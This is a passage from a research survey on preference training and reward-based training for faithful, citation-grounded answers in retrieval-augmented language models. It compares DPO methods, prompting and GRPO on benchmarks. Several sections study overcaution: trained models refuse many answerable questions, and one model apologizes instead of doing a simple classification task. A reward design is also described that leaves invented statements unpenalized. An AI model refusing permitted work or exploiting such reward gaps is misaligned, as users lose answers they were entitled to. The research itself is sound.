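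Ando and Harada then trained five models with DPO on 1,206 of the pairs. Relative to each model's starting level, agreement rose by 11.8% for Llama 1B, 9.1% for Llama 3B and 9.7% for Mistral Large. It fell by 0.2% for Mistral Small and 1.6% for Llama 70B. Llama 1B had started at chance, so its agreement reached only about 56%.

The data may partly explain the low ceiling. Only one person judged each pair, so the study can't show how often two people would agree. Many of the preferences between categories were also close to even. If people often disagree about which sentence needs a citation, no model could match them much more than 60% of the time. The task also involved no documents, so a model could do well at it and still cite the wrong passage.

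### Preferring the passage to memory

*Context-DPO* deals with models that give a memorized answer when the passage contradicts it. To create such conflicts, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) took facts about popular Wikipedia subjects, which models were likely to know, and had GPT-4 write a short description of each subject. A program then replaced the facts with false ones.

One question is about the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the altered text, Moore is American and Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, is president of the United States. The faithful answer is Komšić, and the stubborn answer, which the model gives from memory, is Charles III. Templates turn each chain of facts into a response with its reasoning written out, so nobody has to write or judge the answers. Ordinary DPO then trains the model to prefer the faithful response.

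The same material provides a test, called ConFiQA. It has 6,000 questions that depend on one altered fact, 6,000 that require several steps with one altered fact, and 6,000 in which every step is altered. The main measure is how often the response gives the passage's answer. These are the percentages for the single-fact questions:

| Model | Before training | Opinion-based prompt | Imitation of faithful answers | Context-DPO |
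|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

Context-DPO did best with every model. When every step contained a false fact, the trained models followed the passages about half the time (47% to 55%). They also improved on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, when the passages were altered. They gave the passage's answer 89% to 98% of the time, compared with 78% to 87% for the opinion-based prompt. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with no passage supplied, changed by no more than about two points.

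The comparison with imitation is less convincing. Fine-tuning on the faithful answers barely changed the models. Bi and colleagues take this to mean that imitation can't teach this behavior well, but it could also mean that the imitation training was too light. In *PA-RAG*, imitation had a large effect on citations.

Stronger models did worse on ConFiQA. GPT-4o gave the passage's answer to only 12.1% of the single-fact questions. Bi and colleagues suggest that more advanced models become more confident in what they remember, but some of the passages also look corrupted. In one about the Indian film *Gully Boy*, the program tried to change the film's setting to America, but apparently treated the word "in" as an abbreviation for India and produced "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai". A capable model has good reason to reject such a passage, so a low score may come partly from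 detecting the errors. Training on these pairs may therefore teach a model to accept false passages too readily.

In *SSFO* (Self-Supervised Faithfulness Optimization), Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs without using false facts or labels. They took 900 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with passages, and had the model answer each question once with its passage and once without. They treated the answer written with the passage as the better one, regardless of what either answer said, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

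The first answer in a pair may itself include things the model remembered. Tang and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the answer written without the passage contains the same memorized material, so the contrast between the two suppresses it. During training, both answers became less probable, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. They claim that it is useful here. In a simplified analysis of a single word, the log-probability of any word *z* changes at a rate proportional to

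*W*_z · (*W*_passage − *W*_memory)

where each *W* is the list of numbers that the model uses to score a word as its next output. *W*_passage belongs to the word it would write from the passage, and *W*_memory to the word it would write from memory. Words that resemble the first and not the second should gain the most.

They checked this on MemoTrap, a test that asks for unusual endings to well-known sayings. For example, the model may be told to end "If you want a thing done right, do it" with "right" when it has memorized "yourself". After SSFO, the requested words became more probable and the memorized ones less so, while the probabilities of other words hardly changed.

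A variant called SSFO-λ encourages this by multiplying the worse answer's term in the DPO loss by a number λ above 1. This puts more weight on making the memorized answer less likely. Raising λ from 1 to 1.5 increased the score on NQ-Swap, a version of Natural Questions with altered passages, from 77.2% to 78.8%.

In the main comparison on NQ-Swap, Llama-3-8B scored 73.5% before training, 81.2% with SSFO, 82.8% with SSFO-λ and 82.8% with Context-DPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding scores were 79.4%, 84.2%, 84.9% and 82.1%. SSFO did about as well as Context-DPO while using roughly 800 training examples instead of 5,000, and most of its improvement came from the first 400 to 500.

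However, these scores count a response as correct if the expected answer appears anywhere in it, so a model can do well by copying. In one of Tang and colleagues' own examples, the question is what cultural imperialism is often called, and the passage's answer is "soft power". The SSFO model responded with most of a sentence from the passage, including those words. This is faithful, but it isn't a good answer. Copying might also explain some of the improvement on ELI5, which they measured by overlap with the wording of the reference answer. They didn't score citations.

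### Misleading and irrelevant passages

Unlike Context-DPO and SSFO, Retrieval Preference Optimization (RPO; Yan, Liu and Ling, 2025) aims to make the model follow whichever source is right, its own memory or the documents. The model again answers each question with and without documents, but RPO keeps only the cases where exactly one answer matches the reference, and treats that answer as the better one. If the model remembered the lighthouse's true height of 34 metres but wrote 31 after reading the misprinted leaflet, RPO would train it to prefer 34, even though that answer is unfaithful by the usual definition.

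They argue that ordinary DPO isn't well suited to this. The *Z*(*x*) term in its derivation cancels only if both answers have the same input, but the model wrote one with documents and the other without them. Training can treat both as if the model had written them with the documents, as SSFO does. But the memorized answer may then start out so improbable that DPO can't make it more probable than the other answer. SSFO doesn't have this problem because it always uses the memorized answer as the rejected one.

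RPO's solution is to keep the DPO loss but add a term for the documents themselves inside σ:

± (β ÷ |*D*|) log [π(*D*|*x*) ÷ π_ref(*D*|*x*)]

Here *x* is the question alone, *D* is the text of the retrieved documents and |*D*| is its length. The term has a plus sign when the answer from the documents is better and a minus sign when the memorized answer is better. Training therefore makes useful documents more probable, given the question, and misleading ones less probable. Yan and colleagues intend this as a built-in judgement of whether the documents are relevant. They tested it with LLaMA-2-7B, measuring the percentage of correct answers:

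| Training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA with only wrong passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 22.0 | 52.5 | 18.6 |
| Imitation | 51.3 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 19.5 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 53.6 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 19.3 |
| Imitation, then RPO | 55.8 | 45.3 | 57.6 | 23.5 |

The extra term helped on all these tests, though usually by only a few points. When every passage was wrong, the RPO model gave a wrong answer about three-quarters of the time. Self-RAG, an earlier system that writes several answers and picks the best, did much better on TriviaQA (68.9), but it may need up to 11 model calls per question.

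Passages that are merely irrelevant are a more common problem. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Gold*, call those that look relevant the hardest kind to deal with. Their method, fact-centric preference alignment, identifies useful documents by their factual consistency and trains the model on data the model generated itself. It improved results on four question-answering tests with little training data. *Stable-RAG* (2026) uses DPO to address a related weakness, in which a model makes different errors when the order of the passages changes.

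Small models are particularly easy to distract. *RIMS* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained two of them, with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters, on questions that require facts from several passages. To create the preferred responses, the researchers gave the model the documents and the correct answer and had it write an explanation, which they kept only if it ended in the correct answer. The rejected responses were the model's attempts without that help. The researchers didn't check that these attempts were wrong, so some pairs may contain two correct answers.

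Repeating this gives several better and worse responses to each question. An earlier method, RoseRAG, keeps only the hardest pair, made up of the least probable good response and the most probable bad one. RIMS uses all of them but gives the hard ones more weight. For the bad responses, it replaces the single log-probability in the loss with

(1 ÷ τ) log Σᵢ exp(τ × log π(*y*ᵢ|*x*))

where τ controls how strongly the hardest response dominates. Suppose three bad responses have log-probabilities of −10, −11 and −14, and τ is 1. About 72% of the correction then applies to the first, 27% to the second and 1% to the third. For the good responses, RIMS uses a reversed version that gives the least probable one the most weight.

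These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MultiHopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 29.0 | 15.2 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RoseRAG | 36.6 | 29.6 | 45.4 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RIMS | 39.0 | 32.2 | 52.6 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, untrained | 39.2 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 9.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RoseRAG | 41.4 | 32.4 | 58.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RIMS | 42.6 | 35.8 | 59.0 | 12.4 |

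Both methods did much better than the untrained models. RIMS's advantage over RoseRAG is much smaller. Each test had only 500 questions, so a difference of 1.2 points is six questions. Using more responses per question made results worse on HotpotQA, which weakens the case for including them all.

RIMS seemed to make the model less easily distracted by extra documents. Without RIMS training, the Qwen model got worse on HotpotQA when given more than five documents, while the RIMS version held steady up to ten. With no documents, the two performed about equally, so the training hadn't noticeably damaged the model's stored knowledge.

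### What the labels cost, and what happens to refusals

The cost of these methods depends mainly on what decides which answer is better:

| Method | What marks the better answer | Outside help needed | Main error it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, GopherCite | Human judges | Many human comparisons | Unsupported or unhelpful answers |
| PA-RAG | Reference answers and TRUE | ChatGPT to write good answers | Incomplete answers, bad citations |
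| Ando and Harada | Human judges | 402 people | Citations in the wrong places |
| Context-DPO | Agreement with an altered passage | A fact database, GPT-4 to write passages | Answering from memory |
| SSFO | Whether the model had the passage | Questions and passages only | Answering from memory |
| RPO | Reference answers | Questions with known answers | Trusting the wrong source |
| RIMS | Reference answers | Questions with known answers | Distraction by other passages |

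SSFO needs the fewest resources, but its procedure doesn't check that the preferred answer is good. Comparing responses with reference answers catches mistakes that SSFO would miss, but it tests only whether an answer is correct, so it can reward a model for answering from memory rather than from the documents. PA-RAG is the only DPO method in the table that checks whether the documents support each statement, which requires running an entailment model over tens of thousands of responses.

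None of the DPO methods in the table is designed to teach refusal. The documents in PA-RAG's pairs and the altered passages in Context-DPO's always contain an answer. RPO discards every question that the model gets wrong both with and without documents, although a refusal would often be the best response to these. RIMS may even discourage refusals. Its better responses always end in the correct answer, and its filter doesn't check whether that answer was in the documents, so the model learns to answer even when the search missed it.

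Such training may lead a model to answer every question, as both models did on ASQA in Song and colleagues' experiment without unanswerable questions. But training a model to refuse also has risks. Tang and colleagues tested a Trust-Align version of Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, a reading test that provides a passage with each question. It scored 50.9%, compared with 88.2% for the original model. In another test, they gave it a short biography of a New York politician and asked it to classify the text and pick out the names, but it apologized and said it couldn't find an answer in the search results.

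## Does preference training beat prompting when the two are compared directly?

The main evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who trained nine open models with Trust-Align and tested each on ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. In all 27 combinations, the trained model had a higher Trust-Score than the same model given two worked examples and the refusal prompt. The margin averaged 23 points and ranged from 5 to 59, mostly because the prompt worked far better for some models than for others. On ASQA, for example, the trained models scored between 55 and 70, while the prompted ones scored between 9 and 63.

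Song and colleagues also tested FRONT, Self-RAG and the two ways of adding citations afterwards, by matching texts or with TRUE. Self-RAG trains a model to search when it needs to and to assess its own output. These are the Trust-Scores for two of the nine models (Self-RAG is missing because its released versions use LLaMA-2):

| | LLaMA-3-8b, ASQA | LLaMA-3-8b, QAMPARI | LLaMA-3-8b, ELI5 | Qwen-2.5-7b, ASQA | Qwen-2.5-7b, QAMPARI | Qwen-2.5-7b, ELI5 |
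|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, refusal prompt | 39.36 | 24.92 | 14.74 | 62.91 | 43.96 | 36.51 |
| Citations added later, by matching | 38.10 | 16.35 | 24.91 | 25.88 | 23.27 | 17.03 |
| Citations added later, by TRUE | 30.75 | 14.09 | 22.64 | 30.46 | 27.43 | 15.00 |
| FRONT | 56.67 | 18.91 | 27.18 | 60.98 | 28.12 | 46.34 |
| Trust-Align | 69.23 | 54.95 | 44.87 | 68.28 | 51.42 | 45.04 |

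Trust-Align came first in 26 of the 27 combinations. The exception is Qwen-2.5-7b on ELI5, where FRONT scored 1.3 points higher. FRONT answered 58% of those questions, compared with 21% for Trust-Align, and did better on both correctness and citations. FRONT also uses DPO, so prompting did not come first in any combination.

FRONT's other results show that preference training doesn't always beat prompting. FRONT's training data teaches models to cite but not to refuse. FRONT outscored the refusal prompt with eight of the nine models on ASQA and seven on ELI5, but with only one on QAMPARI. Models should refuse most QAMPARI questions, but every FRONT model answered at least 79% of the questions in the dataset.

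Self-RAG did worse than Trust-Align on all three datasets. With LLaMA-2-7b, it scored 49.28 on ASQA, compared with Trust-Align's 67.51, and the gap was wider on the other two.

### Was the prompt a fair opponent?

The refusal prompt made some models refuse nearly everything, and a win over a model in that state means little. For two of the nine models, Song and colleagues also report scores with the default prompt:

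| | Refusal prompt | Default prompt | Trust-Align | Margin over the better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b, ASQA | 8.76 | 47.85 | 67.51 | 19.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7b, QAMPARI | 13.78 | 14.42 | 51.04 | 36.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7b, ELI5 | 15.57 | 19.65 | 44.39 | 24.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8b, ASQA | 39.36 | 58.50 | 69.23 | 10.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8b, QAMPARI | 24.92 | 20.38 | 54.95 | 30.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8b, ELI5 | 14.74 | 29.28 | 44.87 | 15.6 |

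Preference training beats both prompts in all of these six rows, but the main results overstate its advantage. Its average margin is 36 points over the refusal prompt and 23 points over the better of the two prompts. The margin changes most for LLaMA-2-7b on ASQA, where it falls from 59 points to 20.

The other seven models have no default-prompt scores, so we can only guess how their margins would change with a better prompt. With the refusal prompt, LLaMA-3.2-3b answered only 1.3% of the ASQA questions, and its margin of 42 points would probably shrink a lot with a better prompt. Qwen-2.5-7b is a more useful case because it answered 92% of them with the same prompt. Its margins of 5.4 points on ASQA, 7.5 on QAMPARI and 8.5 on ELI5 are probably closer to what training adds for a model that already works well with the prompt.

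The set-up also favoured the trained models in two smaller ways. Song and colleagues ran them at a temperature of 0.1 and the baselines at 0.5, which makes the baselines' output more random. The trained models had learned from thousands of refusals, whereas the worked examples in the prompt contained none.

The amount of detail in the prompt also matters. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), which studies how models reason about conflicting evidence, found that untrained models already gave competitive grounded answers when the prompt was detailed, but couldn't reliably decide whether to answer. When the prompt was cut to forty words and didn't mention the citation format, the untrained models' grounding scores fell almost to zero, while the fine-tuned models' scores hardly changed. This test favors the fine-tuned models, since the untrained ones had no way to know the format, but it does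 show that training lets the operator use a much shorter prompt. Fine-tuning did not consistently help models settle on the right answer. They did so more often after training in 7 of 12 configurations, which is about what chance would produce.

### The choice of labels

The margin also depends on whether TRUE or word matching alone decides which questions are answerable. These are Song and colleagues' results for LLaMA-3-8b on ASQA under both sets of labels, with the default prompt and after Trust-Align:

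| | Prompted, with TRUE's check | Trained, with TRUE's check | Prompted, word matching only | Trained, word matching only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1_AC | 58.28 | 53.94 | 58.83 | 48.18 |
| F1_GR | 55.62 | 65.49 | 64.47 | 57.60 |
| F1_GC | 61.59 | 88.26 | 62.12 | 88.84 |
| Trust-Score | 58.50 | 69.23 | 61.81 | 64.87 |

With word matching alone, the trained model's lead shrinks from 11 points to 3, and its F1_GR goes from higher than the prompted model's to lower. It answered 56% of the questions, which is slightly too few by TRUE's labels (64% answerable) and far too few by word matching (82%). It still leads overall only because of its citations. On QAMPARI, word matching alone still gives it a 23-point lead over the better prompt, but its F1_GR is again lower.

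The ranking by Trust-Score is the same with either set of labels. But whether training made this model better at choosing when to refuse depends on which set is used, at least when the comparison is with the default prompt. Song and colleagues' statement that the overall trends are the same with both sets is therefore only partly right.

TRUE's labels are probably the more accurate of the two, because they exclude accidental word matches. But they were also used to choose which training inputs should have an apology as the better answer. A model trained on those choices will tend to match TRUE's labels on the test, even where the labels are wrong. Labelling a few hundred of the questions by hand would show how much of the F1_GR gain comes from this effect.

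### How much comes from imitation?

To see what the worse answers add, Song and colleagues fine-tuned the same nine models on the better answers alone. These are the average Trust-Scores:

| | Refusal prompt | Imitation (SFT) | Preference pairs (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 35.8 | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| QAMPARI | 26.3 | 46.5 | 49.2 |
| ELI5 | 23.9 | 39.6 | 42.0 |

Imitation beat the refusal prompt in all 27 combinations and accounts for about nine-tenths of the total gain. LLaMA-3-8b on ASQA is typical, scoring 39.36 with the refusal prompt, 66.45 after imitation and 69.23 after DPO. The default prompt scored 58.50, and imitation still accounts for about 8 of the 11 points gained over it.

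DPO scored higher than imitation in 26 of the 27 combinations. The exception was LLaMA-3.2-1b on ASQA, which answered 64% of the questions after imitation and only 42% after DPO. The benefit of adding worse answers is therefore consistent, but it averages 2.6 points, and some of the individual gains are too small to trust. For example, LLaMA-3-8b scored 44.83 on ELI5 after imitation. After DPO, it scored 44.87 in the main results and 46.88 in a later comparison with closed models, though both scores appear to come from the same trained model. The gain from DPO is therefore either 0.04 or 2.05 points.

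Most of DPO's gain was in citations. On average, the citation score (F1_GC) rose by 4.8 points over imitation, answer correctness (F1_AC) by 2.3 and refusal (F1_GR) by only 0.6. The small gain in refusal is a little surprising for a method that emphasizes refusal so heavily, but it fits the earlier evidence that models learn to refuse mainly by imitating apologies.

Qwen-2.5-3b doesn't follow the pattern, because it gained more from DPO than from imitation. It scored 42.55 on QAMPARI with the refusal prompt, 44.75 after imitation and 50.55 after DPO. On ELI5, the scores were 36.59, 37.40 and 42.97. A model that already responds well to the prompt may have less to learn from good examples. But Qwen-2.5-7b also responded well to the prompt and got most of its gain from imitation, so two models aren't enough to establish a rule.

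The comparison may slightly favor DPO. If the DPO models had already been through imitation training, as the declare-lab page suggests, they had more training in total. But more imitation training is unlikely to have worked as well, since a second round of it in *PA-RAG* raised correctness far less than DPO did.

### A small trained model or a large prompted one?

Someone who can't get good results from a small model could use a larger one instead of training. Song and colleagues tested closed models from 2023 and 2024 with worked examples, and fine-tuned GPT-4o by imitation on the better answers:

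| | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8b, Trust-Align | 69.23 | 55.31 | 46.88 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 67.64 | 38.95 | 49.31 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 69.72 | 40.35 | 49.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 64.36 | 39.78 | 25.92 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.99 | 36.64 | 47.10 |
| GPT-4o, imitation | 71.79 | 57.45 | 49.51 |

The LLaMA-3-8b row uses the scores from the comparison with closed models, and two of those scores are higher than in the main results. The GPT-4o rows are averages of its three component scores, because the totals that Song and colleagues print for GPT-4o don't match the components. The difference matters most on ELI5, where the printed totals rise from 41.58 to 48.99 with training, a gain of 7 points, but the component averages rise by only 2.

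A trained model with eight billion parameters was level with GPT-4 on ASQA, well ahead on QAMPARI and slightly behind on ELI5. On ASQA, GPT-4 had the higher F1_AC (62.96 to 53.94), while the trained model had the higher F1_GR (65.49 to 61.85) and F1_GC (88.26 to 84.35).

Training still helped a much stronger model. On ASQA, imitation raised GPT-4o's F1_GR from 61.40 to 68.62 and its F1_GC from 73.66 to 87.54.

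The QAMPARI results are harder to interpret. Prompted GPT-4o was already good at deciding when to refuse, with an F1_GR of 75.20 compared with 71.11 for the trained LLaMA-3-8b. But its F1_AC was 14.29, less than half of GPT-4's, and fine-tuning raised it to 41.56. The low score was probably caused by the format of GPT-4o's lists, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's zeros under the default prompt.

The same could be true of the small models. With the default prompt, LLaMA-3-8b answered 71% of the QAMPARI questions but had an F1_AC of 5.82. If so, part of the large QAMPARI margin comes from the models learning a format, and a clearer instruction might have achieved that with much less work.

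Song and colleagues offer two explanations for GPT-4's lead on ELI5: the small model has limited capacity, and the flawed three-claim summaries in the training data teach a model to extract too few facts and cite less precisely.

The GPT-4o results favour the second explanation. Fine-tuning on the same answers used to train LLaMA-3-8b lowered GPT-4o's F1_AC on ELI5 from 35.25 to 24.10, close to the trained LLaMA-3-8b's 22.81, even though GPT-4o has far more capacity.

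### Fewer questions answered

The trained models' main disadvantage is that they refuse more questions they could have answered. The precision and recall figures for LLaMA-3-8b on ASQA can be turned back into numbers of questions:

| | Answerable, answered | Answerable, refused | Unanswerable, answered | Unanswerable, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 581 | 29 | 269 | 69 |
| Refusal prompt | 13 | 597 | 1 | 337 |
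| Imitation | 489 | 121 | 165 | 173 |
| Trust-Align | 416 | 194 | 119 | 219 |

Compared with the default prompt, Trust-Align prevented 150 answers to unanswerable questions but added 165 refusals of answerable ones. It correctly chose whether to answer or refuse on 635 of the 948 questions, compared with 650 for the default prompt and 662 for imitation. Its F1_GR is still about 10 points higher than the default prompt's, because F1_GR gives answering and refusing equal weight even though only about a third of the questions call for a refusal.

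Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the use. A law firm might accept one more unnecessary refusal for each unsupported answer it avoids, but the operator of a public help page might not.

The trade-off is much better where the search usually fails. On QAMPARI, the model correctly decided whether to answer or refuse on 505 of 1,000 questions with the default prompt and 775 with Trust-Align. On ELI5, the numbers were 333 and 784. A model that always refused would have been right on 705 and 793 questions but would have answered none, while the trained model attempted 147 answerable questions on QAMPARI and 73 on ELI5.

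The extra refusals also affect correctness. Song and colleagues report that Trust-Align notably improved F1_AC over the baselines with all nine models on QAMPARI, five on ELI5 and only two on ASQA. They use LLaMA-3.2-3b on ASQA to explain the weaker results. FRONT answered 98.7% of the answerable questions, and the Trust-Align model answered 89.0%. A refused question adds nothing to the total, so F1_AC's recall was lower for Trust-Align (66.1) than for FRONT (78.4). Its precision was slightly higher for Trust-Align (54.6 compared with 52.9).

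Contrary to their interpretation, the higher precision doesn't mean that the trained model's individual answers contain more of the available claims. F1_AC's precision divides by all the questions a model answers, including unanswerable ones, so a model can raise it by answering fewer of those. If one divides only by the answerable questions that each model answered, the average answer contains 79% of the available claims for FRONT and 74% for Trust-Align, which also refused more often.

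LLaMA-3-8b does better on the same calculation. Its answers contained about 74% of the available claims both with the default prompt and after Trust-Align, so its lower F1_AC is almost entirely due to refusing more questions.

### What other researchers found

Researchers other than Song and colleagues have also compared trained and prompted models, though apparently not with Trust-Align's preference pairs. Their results are more relevant to training in general and to the quality of the training data.

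The closest to a replication is in *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, by Albarede and colleagues. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with Song and colleagues' prompt and no worked examples, then fine-tuned it on the Trust-Align data:

| | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 61.66 | 67.83 | 6.2 |
| QAMPARI | 28.81 | 43.53 | 14.7 |
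| ELI5 | 42.06 | 44.18 | 2.1 |

These margins are far smaller than those for LLaMA-3-8b, mainly because the untrained model did much better. Fine-tuning lowered F1_AC on ASQA (from 59.81 to 53.64) and both F1_AC and F1_GC on ELI5. The training was probably imitation, since the scores Albarede and colleagues quote for a Trust-Align version of LLaMA-3-8b are the ones Song and colleagues report for imitation.

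Prompted baselines can differ widely between experiments, even for the same model. In Sim and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1% to 4% of the questions, also without worked examples. It can't have refused that often here, because its F1_GR on ASQA was 64.31, and a model that refuses nearly everything scores less than half that. The wording of the prompt, or how the researchers ran the model, can evidently affect scores more than training does.

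Albarede and colleagues then trained a version of the model that doesn't write citations. They label each document with an unusual token such as "AA". While the model writes its answer, a program tracks how highly the model scores each label as the next token, and cites the documents whose labels score highly for at least three-quarters of a sentence. If no document qualifies, the program replaces the answer with a refusal. The method scored 70.86 on ASQA, 47.63 on QAMPARI and 48.94 on ELI5, which is 3 to 5 points more than fine-tuning on the Trust-Align data. It used no preference pairs, but its training set included two further sources, so the method may not account for the whole gain.

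A more recent comparison leaves refusals out. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, tested many methods with Llama3-8B on the ALCE datasets. The first three rows below are prompting methods from Gao and colleagues, and the last three involve training:

| | ASQA citation F1 | QAMPARI citation F1 | ELI5 citation F1 | ASQA correctness | QAMPARI correctness | ELI5 correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
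| Five full passages | 57.9 | 14.3 | 34.3 | 38.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 |
| Summaries | 68.1 | 28.9 | 38.4 | 23.5 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| Snippets | 67.8 | 29.3 | 48.4 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| FRONT | 72.0 | 27.6 | 51.2 | 42.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| SynSciQA++ | 47.1 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 41.2 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| C2-Cite++ | 75.3 | 29.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 | 13.8 | 10.7 |

FRONT, the only method here that uses preference pairs, beats all three prompts on ASQA and ELI5. On QAMPARI, however, prompting with summaries or snippets produced better citations than FRONT, and the plain prompt had the highest correctness score in the table, nearly twice FRONT's. Averaged over the datasets, FRONT's citation score is only 1.8 points higher than that of snippet prompting. But snippets are a poor choice overall because they roughly halved correctness on ASQA compared with full passages.

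Fine-tuning on SynSciQA++, a dataset of synthetic answers with citations, produced worse citations than the plain prompt on ASQA and ELI5. One reason may be that Yu and colleagues used a light form of fine-tuning that changes few parameters. Another may be that the data doesn't resemble the test questions, whereas Trust-Align takes its questions from the training sets of the same three datasets. A team that trains on whatever cited answers it has may therefore get worse citations than it would from a prompt.

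C2-Cite++ learns from the same data with much better results. A model normally treats a citation such as "2" as just a number. Yu and colleagues replace the model's representation of that number with the average of the representations of the words in Document 2, so that the citation carries some of the document's meaning. They also train the model to pick the document whose representation best fits what it has just written. Without the first change, citation F1 on ASQA fell from 75.3 to 48.8. C2-Cite++ beat FRONT on every measure in the table, even though it doesn't learn by comparing better answers with worse ones.

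Training also did well on a task with different rules. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, let a model cite its own knowledge as well as the documents, provided it states how confident it is. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on about 1,000 examples, giving extra weight to the references, citations and confidence scores, and compared it with the same model given two worked examples in the same format. These are the percentages of correct answers:

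| | Documents have the answer, model knows it | Documents have it, model doesn't know it | Documents lack it, model knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 62.9 | 48.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 75.9 | 69.1 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 73.1 | 63.4 | 57.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 85.7 | 71.3 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 81.6 | 69.5 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 84.8 | 76.6 | 73.3 |

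Training added 8 to 21 points and helped both the smaller and the larger Llama. The larger model's gain is useful evidence because Song and colleagues' largest open model has eight billion parameters. The trained 70B model beat prompted GPT-4o in all three situations and DeepSeek-R1 in two. The gap in citations was wider, with references supporting 60% to 79% of the trained 70B model's statements and 42% to 51% of DeepSeek-R1's.

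## Do automatically checked rewards work better than preference pairs?

Preference pairs have to exist before training starts, and the model learns only from the answers in them, which may contain mistakes it would never make itself. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards avoids this because the model writes its own answers during training and a program scores them.

The results are mixed and depend heavily on what the automatic checks measure. When Sim and colleagues trained the same models both ways, training with rewards alone usually worked less well than training on Trust-Align's preference pairs, though adding rewards after the preference training helped on ELI5. Rewards clearly beat DPO in two other comparisons, one about when to abstain and one about long answers.

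### How GRPO works

Most of this research uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training models in mathematics. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one question. Sim and colleagues used groups of eight.
2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group to get the answer's advantage.
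4. An update makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable.

For an answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. For each token, the update tries to increase

min( *w* × *A*ᵢ, clip(*w*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*ᵢ )

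where *w* is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and "clip" keeps *w* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a typical setting, a good answer stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% higher than before. This prevents one lucky answer from changing the model too much. Many versions also include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which DPO builds into its loss.

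DPO needs a better and a worse answer to each question, while GRPO needs only a way to score answers, so nobody has to write a good answer for the model to copy. As the model improves, its mistakes change, and training addresses the new ones. The drawback is that the model must write a group of answers to every question during training, and the program must score them all.

GRPO also can't teach a model something it never does. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that never refuses is never rewarded for refusing, but a preference pair can include a refusal for it to learn from.

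### Rewards for claims, citations and refusals

Sim and colleagues call their version Ground-GRPO. Its reward has four parts:

- **Correctness.** Each statement that contains a gold answer earns 0.5.
- **Citations.** A correct statement earns another 0.5 if an entailment model finds that its citations support it, and loses 0.5 if they don't.
- **Format.** The model earns up to 2 points for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. If the format is wrong, the content earns nothing.
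- **Refusal.** If the question is answerable, any response other than a refusal earns 0.5. If it is unanswerable, a refusal that closely matches the fixed apology earns up to 1 point.

Training has two stages. The first uses 300 answerable questions (100 each from ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5) and leaves out the refusal reward. The second uses all four rewards and 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable.

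Suppose the lighthouse question comes up in the second stage, this time with the correct height of 34 metres in the leaflet. The model writes four answers, all in the right format. The format points are the same for all of them and cancel out, so the table omits them:

| Answer | Claims and citations | Refusal reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date and height, each with the right citation | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +1.26 |
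| Date and height, both citing the leaflet | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.14 |
| Date only, with the right citation | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.14 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.54 |

The model gets no more reward for a correct date with a wrong citation than for leaving the date out. Inventing a statement does not lower the reward, because the program checks citations only for statements that contain a gold answer. For example, if the model added that a storm had damaged the tower in 1902, its reward would stay the same, but its citation score on the test would fall.

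Compared with prompting, Ground-GRPO raised the Trust-Score by an average of 11.5 points for reasoning models and 7.0 points for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The ordinary models improved most in citations (F1_GC rose by 16.4 points). The reasoning models improved on all three parts of the score, especially F1_GR, which rose by 15.2.

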